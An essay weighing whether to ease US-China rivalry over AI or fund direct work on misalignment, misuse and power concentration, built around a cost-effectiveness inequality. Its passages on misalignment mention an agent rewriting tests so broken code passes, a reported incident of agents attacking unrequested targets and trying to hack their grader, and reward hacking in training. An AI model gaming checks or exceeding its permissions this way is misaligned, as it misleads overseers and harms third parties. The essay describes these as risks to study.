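# Easing great-power rivalry over AI compared with direct work on AI risks

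## The three AI risks, the rivalry behind them, and the two kinds of work

Great-power rivalry is competition between the most powerful states for security and advantage. The rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) is mainly between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI models and whose governments see the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. Many people who worry about the dangers of AI also worry about this rivalry, because they think it makes several of those dangers worse at once. Some of them conclude that foundations, officials and young researchers who want AI to go well should prioritize easing the rivalry over work on any single danger. Others think the rivalry is so hard to ease that the same money and effort would do more good elsewhere.

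### Three dangers

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Programmers see a small version of it when they ask an AI agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. That wastes an afternoon's work. People fear the same fault in a system that runs a company's servers or helps to design its own successor, and that has learned to conceal what it is doing.

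Misuse means people using AI to cause serious harm. For example, a man with a grudge and little training in biology might ask a model how to make a dangerous virus, and the model might take him through the steps and correct his mistakes. The model is doing what its user wants, so a method that made every model perfectly obedient would solve misalignment but might make misuse worse.

Concentration of power means a small group using AI to gain or hold power without the usual checks. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some will refuse. If AI systems did most of that work and obeyed only the president, few people would be left to refuse. The small group might also be the heads of a company, or the rulers of a state that has just won a war. *Great power conflict*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice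 organisation that compares world problems, describes the last case, in which an authoritarian victor might use digital surveillance to entrench its power across the globe.

The categories partly overlap. A general who seizes a capital with autonomous drones is both misusing AI and concentrating power. It makes sense to classify this case as concentration of power, because the remedies involve changing who controls the drones and who can stop them, which filtering a chatbot's answers would not do.

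### The contest between the United States and China

According to 80,000 Hours, states have three main reasons to fear falling behind in AI. AI that could do most human jobs might speed up a rival's economy beyond anything seen before, strengthen its armed forces, and win it allies and cultural influence. Some narrower abilities would be alarming by themselves, such as a way to track or disable another country's nuclear weapons. A government that believes its rival is close to such an advantage has a motive to race and, in the worst case, to strike first. American official language already describes stakes this high. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, begins from a contest that will "shape the global balance of power for decades".

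In practice the contest is mostly about computer chips and copying. Washington restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and since November 19, 2026 it has also required licences meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power on such chips in other countries. American companies try to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the efforts against distillation have already slowed Chinese developers and that the new chip rule threatens further delays. The Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Another, Moonshot, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year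 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Companies affected by the rivalry also take part in it. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July the American developer Anthropic urged tighter export controls and argued that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

As of December 2026, American companies lead, and the best Chinese models trail by some months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures what models can do, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre estimated that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came so close to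 the frontier that the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November, with the new restrictions in force, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

### How rivalry could make AI more dangerous

Rivalry between great powers could do damage without a war. 80,000 Hours notes that high tension was dangerous during the Cold War even though the two superpowers never fought each other directly. People who hold this view point to three ways that high tension could lead to a disaster involving AI.

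One risk is that rivalry leaves less time for safety. Testing a model for hidden faults and building safeguards against misuse can each take weeks or months. A developer with no close competitor can accept that delay, but one who believes a rival is close behind will count each week of testing as a week of lost lead and may take less care in order to get there first. This is what "racing" means in this debate. Tse (2018) discussed the risk in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out where time and money do most good). He feared that competitive pressure would lead developers of advanced AI to trade safety away, and cited as a precedent India's nuclear weapons programme, which began after its 1962 war with China. The Indian case supports only part of this argument, since it shows a state pursuing a dangerous technology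 because of a conflict but does not show whether the state was any less careful in building it.

A seven-month lead also doesn't necessarily give American companies seven months to spend on safety. The time available depends on how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The larger the American part, the more a US slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy, and the longer American companies could wait without losing their lead.

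Rivalry may also make states less willing to cooperate, even on matters where both would gain. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan. That same year, according to 80,000 Hours, Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine had soured relations with the West. Quarrels over territory can therefore disrupt talks on unrelated dangers, and talks on AI are probably vulnerable too. These cases are better evidence than India's bomb because they show rivalry disrupting cooperation, though they don't show how much danger the lost talks would have removed. The American and Chinese governments have at least a shared subject for talks on AI, since both have voiced concern about its risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

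A state that fears its rival also does its most important work in secret and looks for weapons in it. During the Cold War, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from research facilities killed dozens of people. A secret AI programme would share some features of these weapons programmes. Few outsiders could check its systems for misalignment. Its products would include weapons, and AI weapons may fight faster than people can follow or call off. Power would also become concentrated, because a handful of officials would control the country's most capable systems with little scrutiny from courts, legislators or the press. This last step is an inference from how secret programmes work, and no one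 has yet seen it happen with AI of this strength.

Each of the three routes affects some of the three risks more than others. Lost time for safety work could mostly worsen misalignment and the kinds of misuse that good safeguards would have stopped. Secrecy matters most for concentration of power. A lone criminal with a downloaded model would be dangerous even if the great powers were on good terms, though less so if governments shared warnings and agreed on rules for what developers may release.

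### One habit, many diseases

A risk factor is a condition that makes other disasters more likely without being one itself. Tse explained the term, which comes from medicine, with the example of smoking. Smoking kills people by making lung cancer and many other diseases more likely, so getting people to stop smoking prevents a little of each. Tse argued that conflict between great powers is similar. It can lead to catastrophe through nuclear war and famine, or through a careless race to build advanced AI, so reducing conflict reduces all of these risks together.

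Applied to AI, this is the common-cause claim that easing the rivalry deserves priority because rivalry raises several AI risks at once. The argument is serious because funding alignment research usually reduces only misalignment, whereas easing tension between the US and China somewhat reduces every risk that the tension affects, including risks nobody has thought of yet. Easing tension would help even if war were unlikely. Tse agreed with his host's suggestion that most of the danger lies in rivalry and escalation, with open war only a part of it.

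But tobacco control became a public-health priority both because smoking causes many diseases and because governments found ways to reduce smoking, most importantly by taxing tobacco. Tse thought that measures such as dialogue and trade might reduce the risk of conflict between great powers, but he called his discussion of them speculative. Solvability was the variable he was most uncertain about. He said that dialogue might be of little use between states whose interests don't already align to some degree, and that trade keeps the peace only under particular circumstances. He mainly recommended more research.

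Great-power rivalry raises the risks from AI, but AI can also intensify the rivalry. Tse thought that new technologies could drive great powers into conflict, much as a lower tobacco tax leads to more smoking, and 80,000 Hours argues that the prospect of powerful AI gives states a new reason to fear each other. People trying to ease the rivalry therefore have to do so while AI keeps adding to it.

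### The case for taking the risks one at a time

The best-known opposing view comes from 80,000 Hours, which ranks great-power war among the world's top problems and accepts that international tension is a risk factor, but advises most readers to work on something more specific. Its profile gives the example of a state releasing a deadly germ, either by accident or in desperation while losing a war. One could try to prevent the hostility that leads the state to keep such germs, or take the hostility as given and work on how states govern and control dangerous biological agents. The second course does nothing about the other dangers of hostility, but it offers more concrete proposals to work on.

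In its profile, 80,000 Hours lists five ways great-power conflict could lead to catastrophe (conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies), so easing tension reduces five risks at once. But its best guess is that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is "at least 10 times harder" than reducing a specific risk, such as a catastrophe from biotechnology, by the same amount. If it is 10 times harder but reduces five risks, the same effort achieves half as much. This fits 80,000 Hours' advice to work on great-power war only if you would be at least two or three times more effective there than on a specific risk.

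The profile labels this calculation as very rough, and the number shouldn't be applied to AI unchanged. It concerns the chance of war, and modestly easing the competition over AI might or might not be much easier than making war less likely. AI is also only one of the five paths counted, so someone who cares only about AI risks can't claim the full fivefold benefit. The general objection still applies, however, because working on a cause of many dangers can be the wrong choice if effort hardly changes that cause.

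### The options

Work on the rivalry takes several forms. One is talks, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track one talks are between officials, who can commit their governments, as in the 2026 summits between Washington and Beijing. Track two talks are between private experts only, such as scientists, scholars and retired officers, who can speak more freely because they can't commit anyone. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, and the officials usually attend in a private capacity. Talks on any track may lead to confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test. These measures don't limit either side's forces, but they lower the chance that one side will misread the other. An incident on October 27, 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, shows why they are needed. An American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation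 error. Soviet commanders sent up fighters, the Americans sent up nuclear-armed fighters, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation.

Direct work targets one AI risk without trying to change world politics. Alignment researchers look for ways to train AI systems to do what people intend, and to detect the ones that don't. Misuse safeguards include models that refuse to help with weapons, checks on who buys synthetic DNA, and better defences against cyberattack. Measures against concentration of power are the least developed of the three. They include laws on who may give orders to military AI, outside inspection of the most capable systems for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop a company's chief executive from secretly using its best model.

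A funder choosing between these options needs to know what one more person or dollar would achieve in each, and the size of the underlying problem is a poor guide to that. Smoking kills far more people than rabies, but if a health ministry already spends heavily against smoking and a village has no rabies vaccine, the next thousand dollars should probably go to the vaccine. Similarly, rivalry could lie behind most of the risk from AI, and easing it could still be a bad use of the next grant if the grant would change nothing in Beijing or Washington. Alignment could be the more tractable problem and still gain little from one more researcher if the field were already full. The comparison depends on how much total risk falls when rivalry eases, how far a given effort eases it, and how many people are already trying.

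## Turning the priority claim into a test

Effective altruists usually compare problems on three counts. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much of it a given increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into arithmetic by writing each factor as a ratio:

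- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When a funder multiplies the three factors, the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving 1% of a disease saves 500 lives, that raising the budget by 10% solves 1% of it, and that $1 million raises the budget by 10%. Another $1 million then saves 500 lives. If the budget were ten times larger, the same $1 million would raise it by only 1% and save about 50 lives.

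The ratios help because people who score the three factors by feel can count the same fact twice, a danger mentioned in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. For example, a funder might mark diplomacy down as hard because the easy openings are gone, then mark it down again as crowded, even though the openings are gone because of the crowding.

### Ord's button

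Malaria kills people directly, so the value of ending it is fairly clear, but great-power rivalry does much of its damage through other dangers, so a funder needs a way to decide how much of that damage to count. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed one in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. Ord uses "risk factor" much as Tse does, for anything that indirectly raises total existential risk. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that people tend to divide the subject into "silos" such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and to see work on broader problems as a different kind of project.

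Ord measures a risk factor by imagining it removed. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a March 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours, he supposed that someone could press a button and guarantee a century without great-power war. The size of the factor is the number of percentage points by which total risk would then fall. His own guess was about a tenth of the total. A funder can ask the same question about asteroids, and so compare a risk factor directly with a risk. Ord thought that many effective altruists had failed to make this comparison. They would admire someone who worked on asteroids but doubt that someone trying to calm relations between China and America was one of them, although the asteroid risk is far below 1% over a century.

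The sizes of risk factors measured this way don't add up to the total risk. Imagine a disaster that happens only if two governments are racing and a company also skips its safety tests. Stopping the race would prevent it, and so would forcing the company to run the tests. The full risk of this disaster is therefore counted under both factors, even though doing the second after the first would remove no further risk. Ord accepts this because each measurement changes one factor and leaves the others as they are. For a funder, this means that even if rivalry accounted for half of all AI risk, direct work might still be able to remove the same half.

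Ord's measure covers only importance. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he puts much work into the size of each risk and hardly any into tractability. When tractability is equal or unknown, Ord says the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to what each adds to total risk. The critique traces this rule to an article by Cotton-Barratt, who stated it as a conjecture without proof. The rule is weak support for putting rivalry first, even though rivalry may add a lot to total risk and nobody knows how tractable it is. It applies to the world's whole budget, while a funder has to decide where to send the next dollar. It is also unclear how to divide a budget in proportion to factors that overlap.

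### The inequality

Testing the common-cause claim requires a slightly different button, one that lowers rivalry as a whole, because racing and secrecy can do harm without a war. It should reduce rivalry only to the lowest level anyone could realistically reach, because no programme will leave two such powerful states with nothing to compete over.

Let r_i be the size of AI risk i, where i stands for misalignment, misuse or concentration of power. A funder can measure r_i in percentage points, as the chance of that kind of catastrophe over a fixed period, and scale it up if that kind would be worse than the others. Let s_i be the share of that risk that pressing the button would remove. Pressing it would then cut risk i by s_i × r_i, and total AI risk by the sum of these products over all the risks, Σ(s_j × r_j). This sum is the leverage of the full drop in rivalry.

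No grant can achieve the full drop in rivalry that pressing the button would. Let q be the share of that drop achieved by a particular programme, such as a series of meetings between American and Chinese scientists. If risk falls in proportion to rivalry, the programme reduces risk by q × Σ(s_j × r_j).

The same money could pay for a direct programme aimed at one risk. Let d_i be the share of risk i that this programme would remove if competition didn't interfere. Some of the gain may be lost, however. Alignment researchers might develop a good test for deceptive models, and a developer in a hurry might skip it to save a week, or might treat the extra safety as permission to go faster. Let h_i be the part of the gain that competition destroys in this way. The direct programme then removes (1 − h_i) × d_i × r_i, and easing rivalry wins only if

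q × Σ(s_j × r_j) > (1 − h_i) × d_i × r_i

Since the two programmes cost the same, the one on the larger side of the comparison also does more good per dollar. Both q and d_i combine tractability with neglectedness, because each is the additional share of a problem that this money would solve, given what others already spend. Crowding lowers q or d_i, so a funder who has estimated them properly shouldn't subtract anything more for crowding.

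To deserve priority, easing rivalry has to beat the best direct programme available, whichever risk that programme addresses. The result also depends on how broadly each option is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to do better than broad ones in such comparisons. Combating malaria looks more pressing than global health, for example, because it is an especially promising part of global health. Comparing "US-China relations" with "tests for hidden goals in AI models" therefore favours direct work. Comparing the most promising dialogue with the whole of alignment research favours easing rivalry.

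Some of the uncertainty in these quantities has little effect on the choice between programmes. People will disagree about the lowest attainable level of rivalry, but a funder who imagines a drop twice as large should find s_i about twice as large and q half as large, so their product hardly changes. The sizes of the risks are guesses about events that have never happened, and Ord's critics see no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. But only their relative sizes affect the choice. If every AI risk were ten times smaller than a funder believes, both sides of the inequality would shrink tenfold and the same programme would still be the better choice.

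### "It affects everything"

People who make the common-cause claim usually argue that the sum on the left is large. They may be right about that and still wrong about priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three AI risks is 4 percentage points and pressing the button would halve them all. The leverage is then 6 points, so pressing the button would do more good than ending misalignment altogether. But if the programme on offer achieves only one ten-thousandth of the drop, it removes 0.0006 points. A direct programme that would remove a thousandth of misalignment, but loses a quarter of that gain to competition, removes 0.003 points, five times as much.

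There is some reason to expect a tiny q when a risk factor is very large. Ord warned that almost everything may affect such a factor, so any one person can change it very little. Relations between Washington and Beijing also depend on elections, tariffs, Taiwan and the moods of two presidents, so a dialogue is one influence among many. Ord called his own idea "a dangerous observation" because people could use it to justify generic work on things that everyone already considers important. Better education, for example, probably lowers existential risk, but it is far from neglected.

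Counting the risks that rivalry affects can also mislead, because the button may remove only part of each one. If there are three equal risks and the button would remove a third of each, the total removed equals one whole risk. Easing rivalry then beats direct work only if q is greater than (1 − h_i) × d_i, just as if rivalry were a single problem of ordinary size.

### "It is hard, so skip it"

Dismissing easing rivalry because it is hard would be equally hasty, since its extra leverage may outweigh the extra difficulty. With the invented numbers above, the two programmes break even when q is one in 2,000, half of d_i. A dialogue that achieved one part in 1,500 of the attainable drop would therefore outperform the direct programme, even though it made less progress on its own problem than the direct programme made on misalignment.

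Ageing is a similar case. It contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think preventing it would be very hard. 80,000 Hours considers this difficulty a major reason not to work on ageing now, but accepts that the size and neglect of the problem could outweigh it.

Differences in tractability may also be smaller than people assume. When 80,000 Hours revised its framework in 2017, it suggested that doubling the resources for a problem might solve 10 to 100% of it where progress is easy and about 1% where progress is slow. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that one problem can easily be 300 times larger than another, but that calling one 100 times more tractable is a much stronger claim. For that to be true, the first problem must be unusually tractable, the second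 must have no feasible plan, or returns must depart strongly from the usual logarithmic pattern, in which each doubling of the budget solves about the same amount. A sceptic about easing rivalry might say that nobody has a feasible plan, but would then need to explain why the existing plans won't work. These comparisons are about doublings, and doubling the effort on a crowded problem costs far more than on a neglected one. That makes q smaller for a given grant, even if rivalry is no harder than other problems.

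A programme that will probably fail can still have a respectable q. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. If a dialogue has one chance in a thousand of leading to an agreement that achieves a tenth of the attainable drop, its q is one in ten thousand, even though it will most likely fail. A low average for the whole field doesn't show that every programme in it is weak, because Ord thinks some opportunities are a hundred times better than others.

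Direct work can also be hard. The critics of *The Precipice* suggest that scientists understand biological risks fairly well, so most of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and regulation. They think uncertainty about how to align advanced AI should perhaps lower our estimate of how tractable alignment is. That would reduce d_i for misalignment, and fierce competition would reduce the gain further by raising h_i.

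### What the inequality leaves out

The two programmes compete for one grant in this test, but each kind of work can help the other. Calmer relations would lower h_i, because developers who worry less about falling behind are freer to use what alignment researchers find. Most of this effect already belongs in s_i, which should include whatever existing safety work would achieve in a calmer world. The test leaves out only the interaction between the two new programmes, which is very small for small grants because it is the product of two tiny fractions. The interaction could be large for a government that could change both its relations with China and its domestic safety rules, and doing some of each would probably be better than choosing one. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks that a large group of people working together should usually spread out over several problems.

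Direct work on one risk can also ease rivalry or reduce other risks, but these benefits are easier to overlook. A technical programme might give inspectors a way to check that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, and so make an agreement possible. Better security at AI companies might reduce both misuse and concentration of power. The right-hand side includes only one risk, so a funder should add these benefits to it before comparing the two sides.

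Safety gains may also come in jumps. Multiplying by q assumes that a tenth of the drop in rivalry brings a tenth of the reduction in risk. But two governments might keep racing until they trust each other enough to sign an agreement, in which case most of the reduction in risk would come from the last part of the improvement in relations. Or the first modest improvement might matter most, because it prevents the worst misunderstandings. 80,000 Hours expects that effort on a problem usually has diminishing returns, but we can't infer from this how risk changes as rivalry falls. A funder who expects jumps should estimate the fall in risk from each possible outcome and average those estimates instead of multiplying by q.

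Some values of s_i may be negative, because easing rivalry could make some risks worse. Rival governments watch each other, and a ruler planning to use AI against domestic opponents might hesitate if a foreign rival were likely to expose the plan. If the invented button halved misalignment and misuse but made concentration of power worse by half, its leverage would fall from 6 points to 2, and a programme to ease rivalry would need three times the q to beat direct work.

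## How much of each AI risk depends on rivalry

Whether easing rivalry deserves priority depends heavily on s_i, the share of each AI risk that would disappear if the rivalry did. The best-known estimates of the danger from great-power conflict cover war and treat AI as one weapon among several, so they don't give this share.

### What the published estimates measure

Toby Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk. He puts the total risk at one in six over a century, so war's share is roughly 1.7 percentage points. 80,000 Hours notes that this would make great-power war a much larger contributor than all natural risks combined, including asteroids and volcanoes. Ord's figure is a judgement, and it is hard to divide among the AI risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear whether even his separate figure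 for "unaligned AI" covers deliberate misuse.

Stephen Clare, who studied the question at the charity Founders Pledge, built a more detailed model in 2022. He listed the ways a great-power war could lead to an existential catastrophe, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied them. On one path, the winner permanently imposes its values on the world. Clare gave a 1% chance that a war would end in a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that the takeover would be permanent, for a combined chance of one in 10,000. He estimated a much higher risk from new weapons. He thought it more likely than not that someone would invent transformative weapons this century. He gave a 30–70% chance that they would be used if a war then broke out, and a 0.5–25% chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe.

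Clare's total was 1–2% before 2100, with more than 99% of it from future weapons technology. That category includes AI, biotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of, and he called AI's share a key open question. He expected some of his probabilities to change tenfold with further research.

Clare also estimated the risk from such weapons without a war, for example through an accident. He put the chance that they would be used at 5–30%, and the chance that their use would cause a catastrophe at 0.1–15%. Taking the middle of each range, a new weapon would have about a 6.4% chance of causing a catastrophe in a world with a great-power war and a 1.3% chance in a world without one. Even in this model, then, preventing war would leave about a fifth of the risk.

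The most important omission is tension that never becomes war. Clare described it as a separate route to catastrophe but left it out of the model because he was too uncertain about how it works. He thought hostility probably makes cooperation harder and speeds up the development of dangerous weapons. But it might also lead states to build better defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once, as it could if every country copied one bad pandemic policy. He didn't know which effects were larger. The common-cause claim rests mostly on this kind of tension, since governments and companies can rush, keep secrets and refuse to cooperate in peacetime. The 1–2% is therefore an incomplete estimate of the benefit of easing rivalry over AI, because it excludes the effects that most of the argument depends on.

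The profile by 80,000 Hours has the same gap. Its best guess is a 0.05–2% chance that a war this century seriously damages the long-term future. The low end starts from a 0.01% risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons, half of it due to great-power conflict. 80,000 Hours assumes that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each add the same 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%. The high end starts from a statistical model of past wars by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which implies that each war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. Fifty wars in a century would raise that to 1.5%, which 80,000 Hours considers too high and lowers to 1%. It then doubles both ends to allow for wars that kill fewer people but still change the world's course.

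AI's contribution to the low end is thus a placeholder copied from the estimate for nuclear weapons. The profile states that its range leaves out the harm conflict does by breaking down cooperation, such as a higher risk that someone mistakenly deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system. The profile is also not an independent check on Clare's model, because it reuses a 45% chance of great-power war this century, which *Can a war cause human extinction once again not on priors* attributes to Clare.

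### Is there a race between states?

If tension makes AI more dangerous mainly through racing, it matters whether the two governments are racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. American politicians do talk about such a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans on most mental tasks, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese leaders, at least in public, don't obviously talk or behave as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first.

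Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI governance researcher, who concluded that the story of a China locked in a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat because they gain from it. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than most officials do and would benefit from lighter regulation. Arms manufacturers had similar motives in earlier scares about foreign weapons.

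The paper also cites Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, under certain conditions, as a reason to doubt that the United States is racing consistently. That evidence has weakened since the paper appeared in October 2026, because the November chip rule made American policy stricter again.

There is evidence on the other side. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the government set up a third national investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called human-level AI the company's primary objective, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

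These facts show that China wants to lead in AI and will spend heavily on it, but not that it is rushing to build superintelligence. A government can want a strong AI industry for the same reasons it wants a strong car industry. We would also expect a country that can't rely on buying American chips to fund domestic ones. And Alibaba is a company, which may not share its government's priorities. But we can learn little from public behaviour about a programme that a government wants to hide. The safest reading is that China is competing hard in AI, and that nobody outside its leadership knows whether it would take large risks to come first.

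Racing can do harm even if only one side believes in the race. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning it. American companies build the most capable models, so carelessness on their part is especially dangerous whatever Beijing intends. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, easing rivalry partly means changing minds in Washington, and a meeting with Chinese scientists helps only if American officials hear what was learned there. Rendall and colleagues also warn that the belief in a race could come true, because China may feel forced to race if it concludes that the United States is racing.

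### Competition between companies

American AI companies also race each other, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), though he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. He describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in front and preparing to go public.

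The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei's second essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). So if one of them spends another month on testing, the competitor most likely to overtake it is usually American. In July, 1,386 employees of these companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

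A company can still slow down a little. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

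Six weeks at one company probably changes the overall pace very little, since its competitors carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's forecasting model to test another of the essay's proposals, that companies wait before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. In the forecasting model, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised, delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

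Both waits are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment. But their length doesn't measure all of the benefit, because the six weeks may make Anthropic's next model safer and harder to steal even if the rest of the industry continues at almost the same speed.

Companies could gain more time by slowing down together, but American law may forbid it. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The alleged agreement was made largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of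 the other three companies publicly endorsed his proposals. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible. The government could do that without China's consent. Only the last of the three steps in his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, needs China's cooperation. The first step places outside evaluators inside each company, and the second has companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed.

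A funder should therefore not count all racing as a result of great-power rivalry. But that rivalry does interact with competition between companies. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that regulation would let competitors get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Better relations with China wouldn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing, but they would remove one of the strongest arguments against a law that slowed both. So some of the danger from company competition belongs in s_i.

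### Misalignment

Besides leaving less time for safety research, a race takes people away from it and makes joint research between rivals harder.

People who accept what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine feel the most pressure to race. On this view, the first state or company to build superintelligence would use it to speed up its own AI research, so its lead would keep growing. It could then develop weapons that no rival could resist. If so, being three months behind could mean losing forever. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse. But the doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Without that assumption, states and companies have much less reason to hurry, because the winner might only be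 the first to lose control.

Much of the danger from AI would remain even if great-power rivalry ended. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also see only a system's behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's engineers would still have needed to work out how to prevent this if relations with China had been friendlier, though they might have had more time to do it.

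Other developers also pose a risk. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build human-level AI, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would reduce this risk only if the two governments also restrained the other developers.

How much rivalry matters here depends mostly on how long it takes to solve alignment. Amodei hopes for great progress from an extra year or two, which is longer than the six to 12 months by which he says American companies are usually ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Even if an American slowdown also slowed Chinese developers, the time available would probably be less than Lifland thinks is needed.

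If a few more months of careful work would be enough to align AI, American rules could provide most of that time, and rivalry might account for only a tenth of misalignment risk. If the work takes a decade, neither country could safely wait alone, and rivalry might account for half or more. Both fractions are guesses. Two funders who agree about China could still reach very different values of s_i if they disagree about how long the technical work will take.

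### Misuse

Rivalry matters far more to misuse by governments than to misuse by criminals or terrorists. Two governments preparing to fight each other have reason to put AI into their weapons quickly, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated the decision to retaliate. Spies can count missiles, but AI is much harder to measure, so both sides might expect to win the same war. A state might also strike first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its hidden submarines.

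Researchers disagree about how large this danger is. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war to stop software development that looks harmless, though they think it might do so if its rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. However large the danger is, nearly all of it would disappear if the great powers no longer feared each other.

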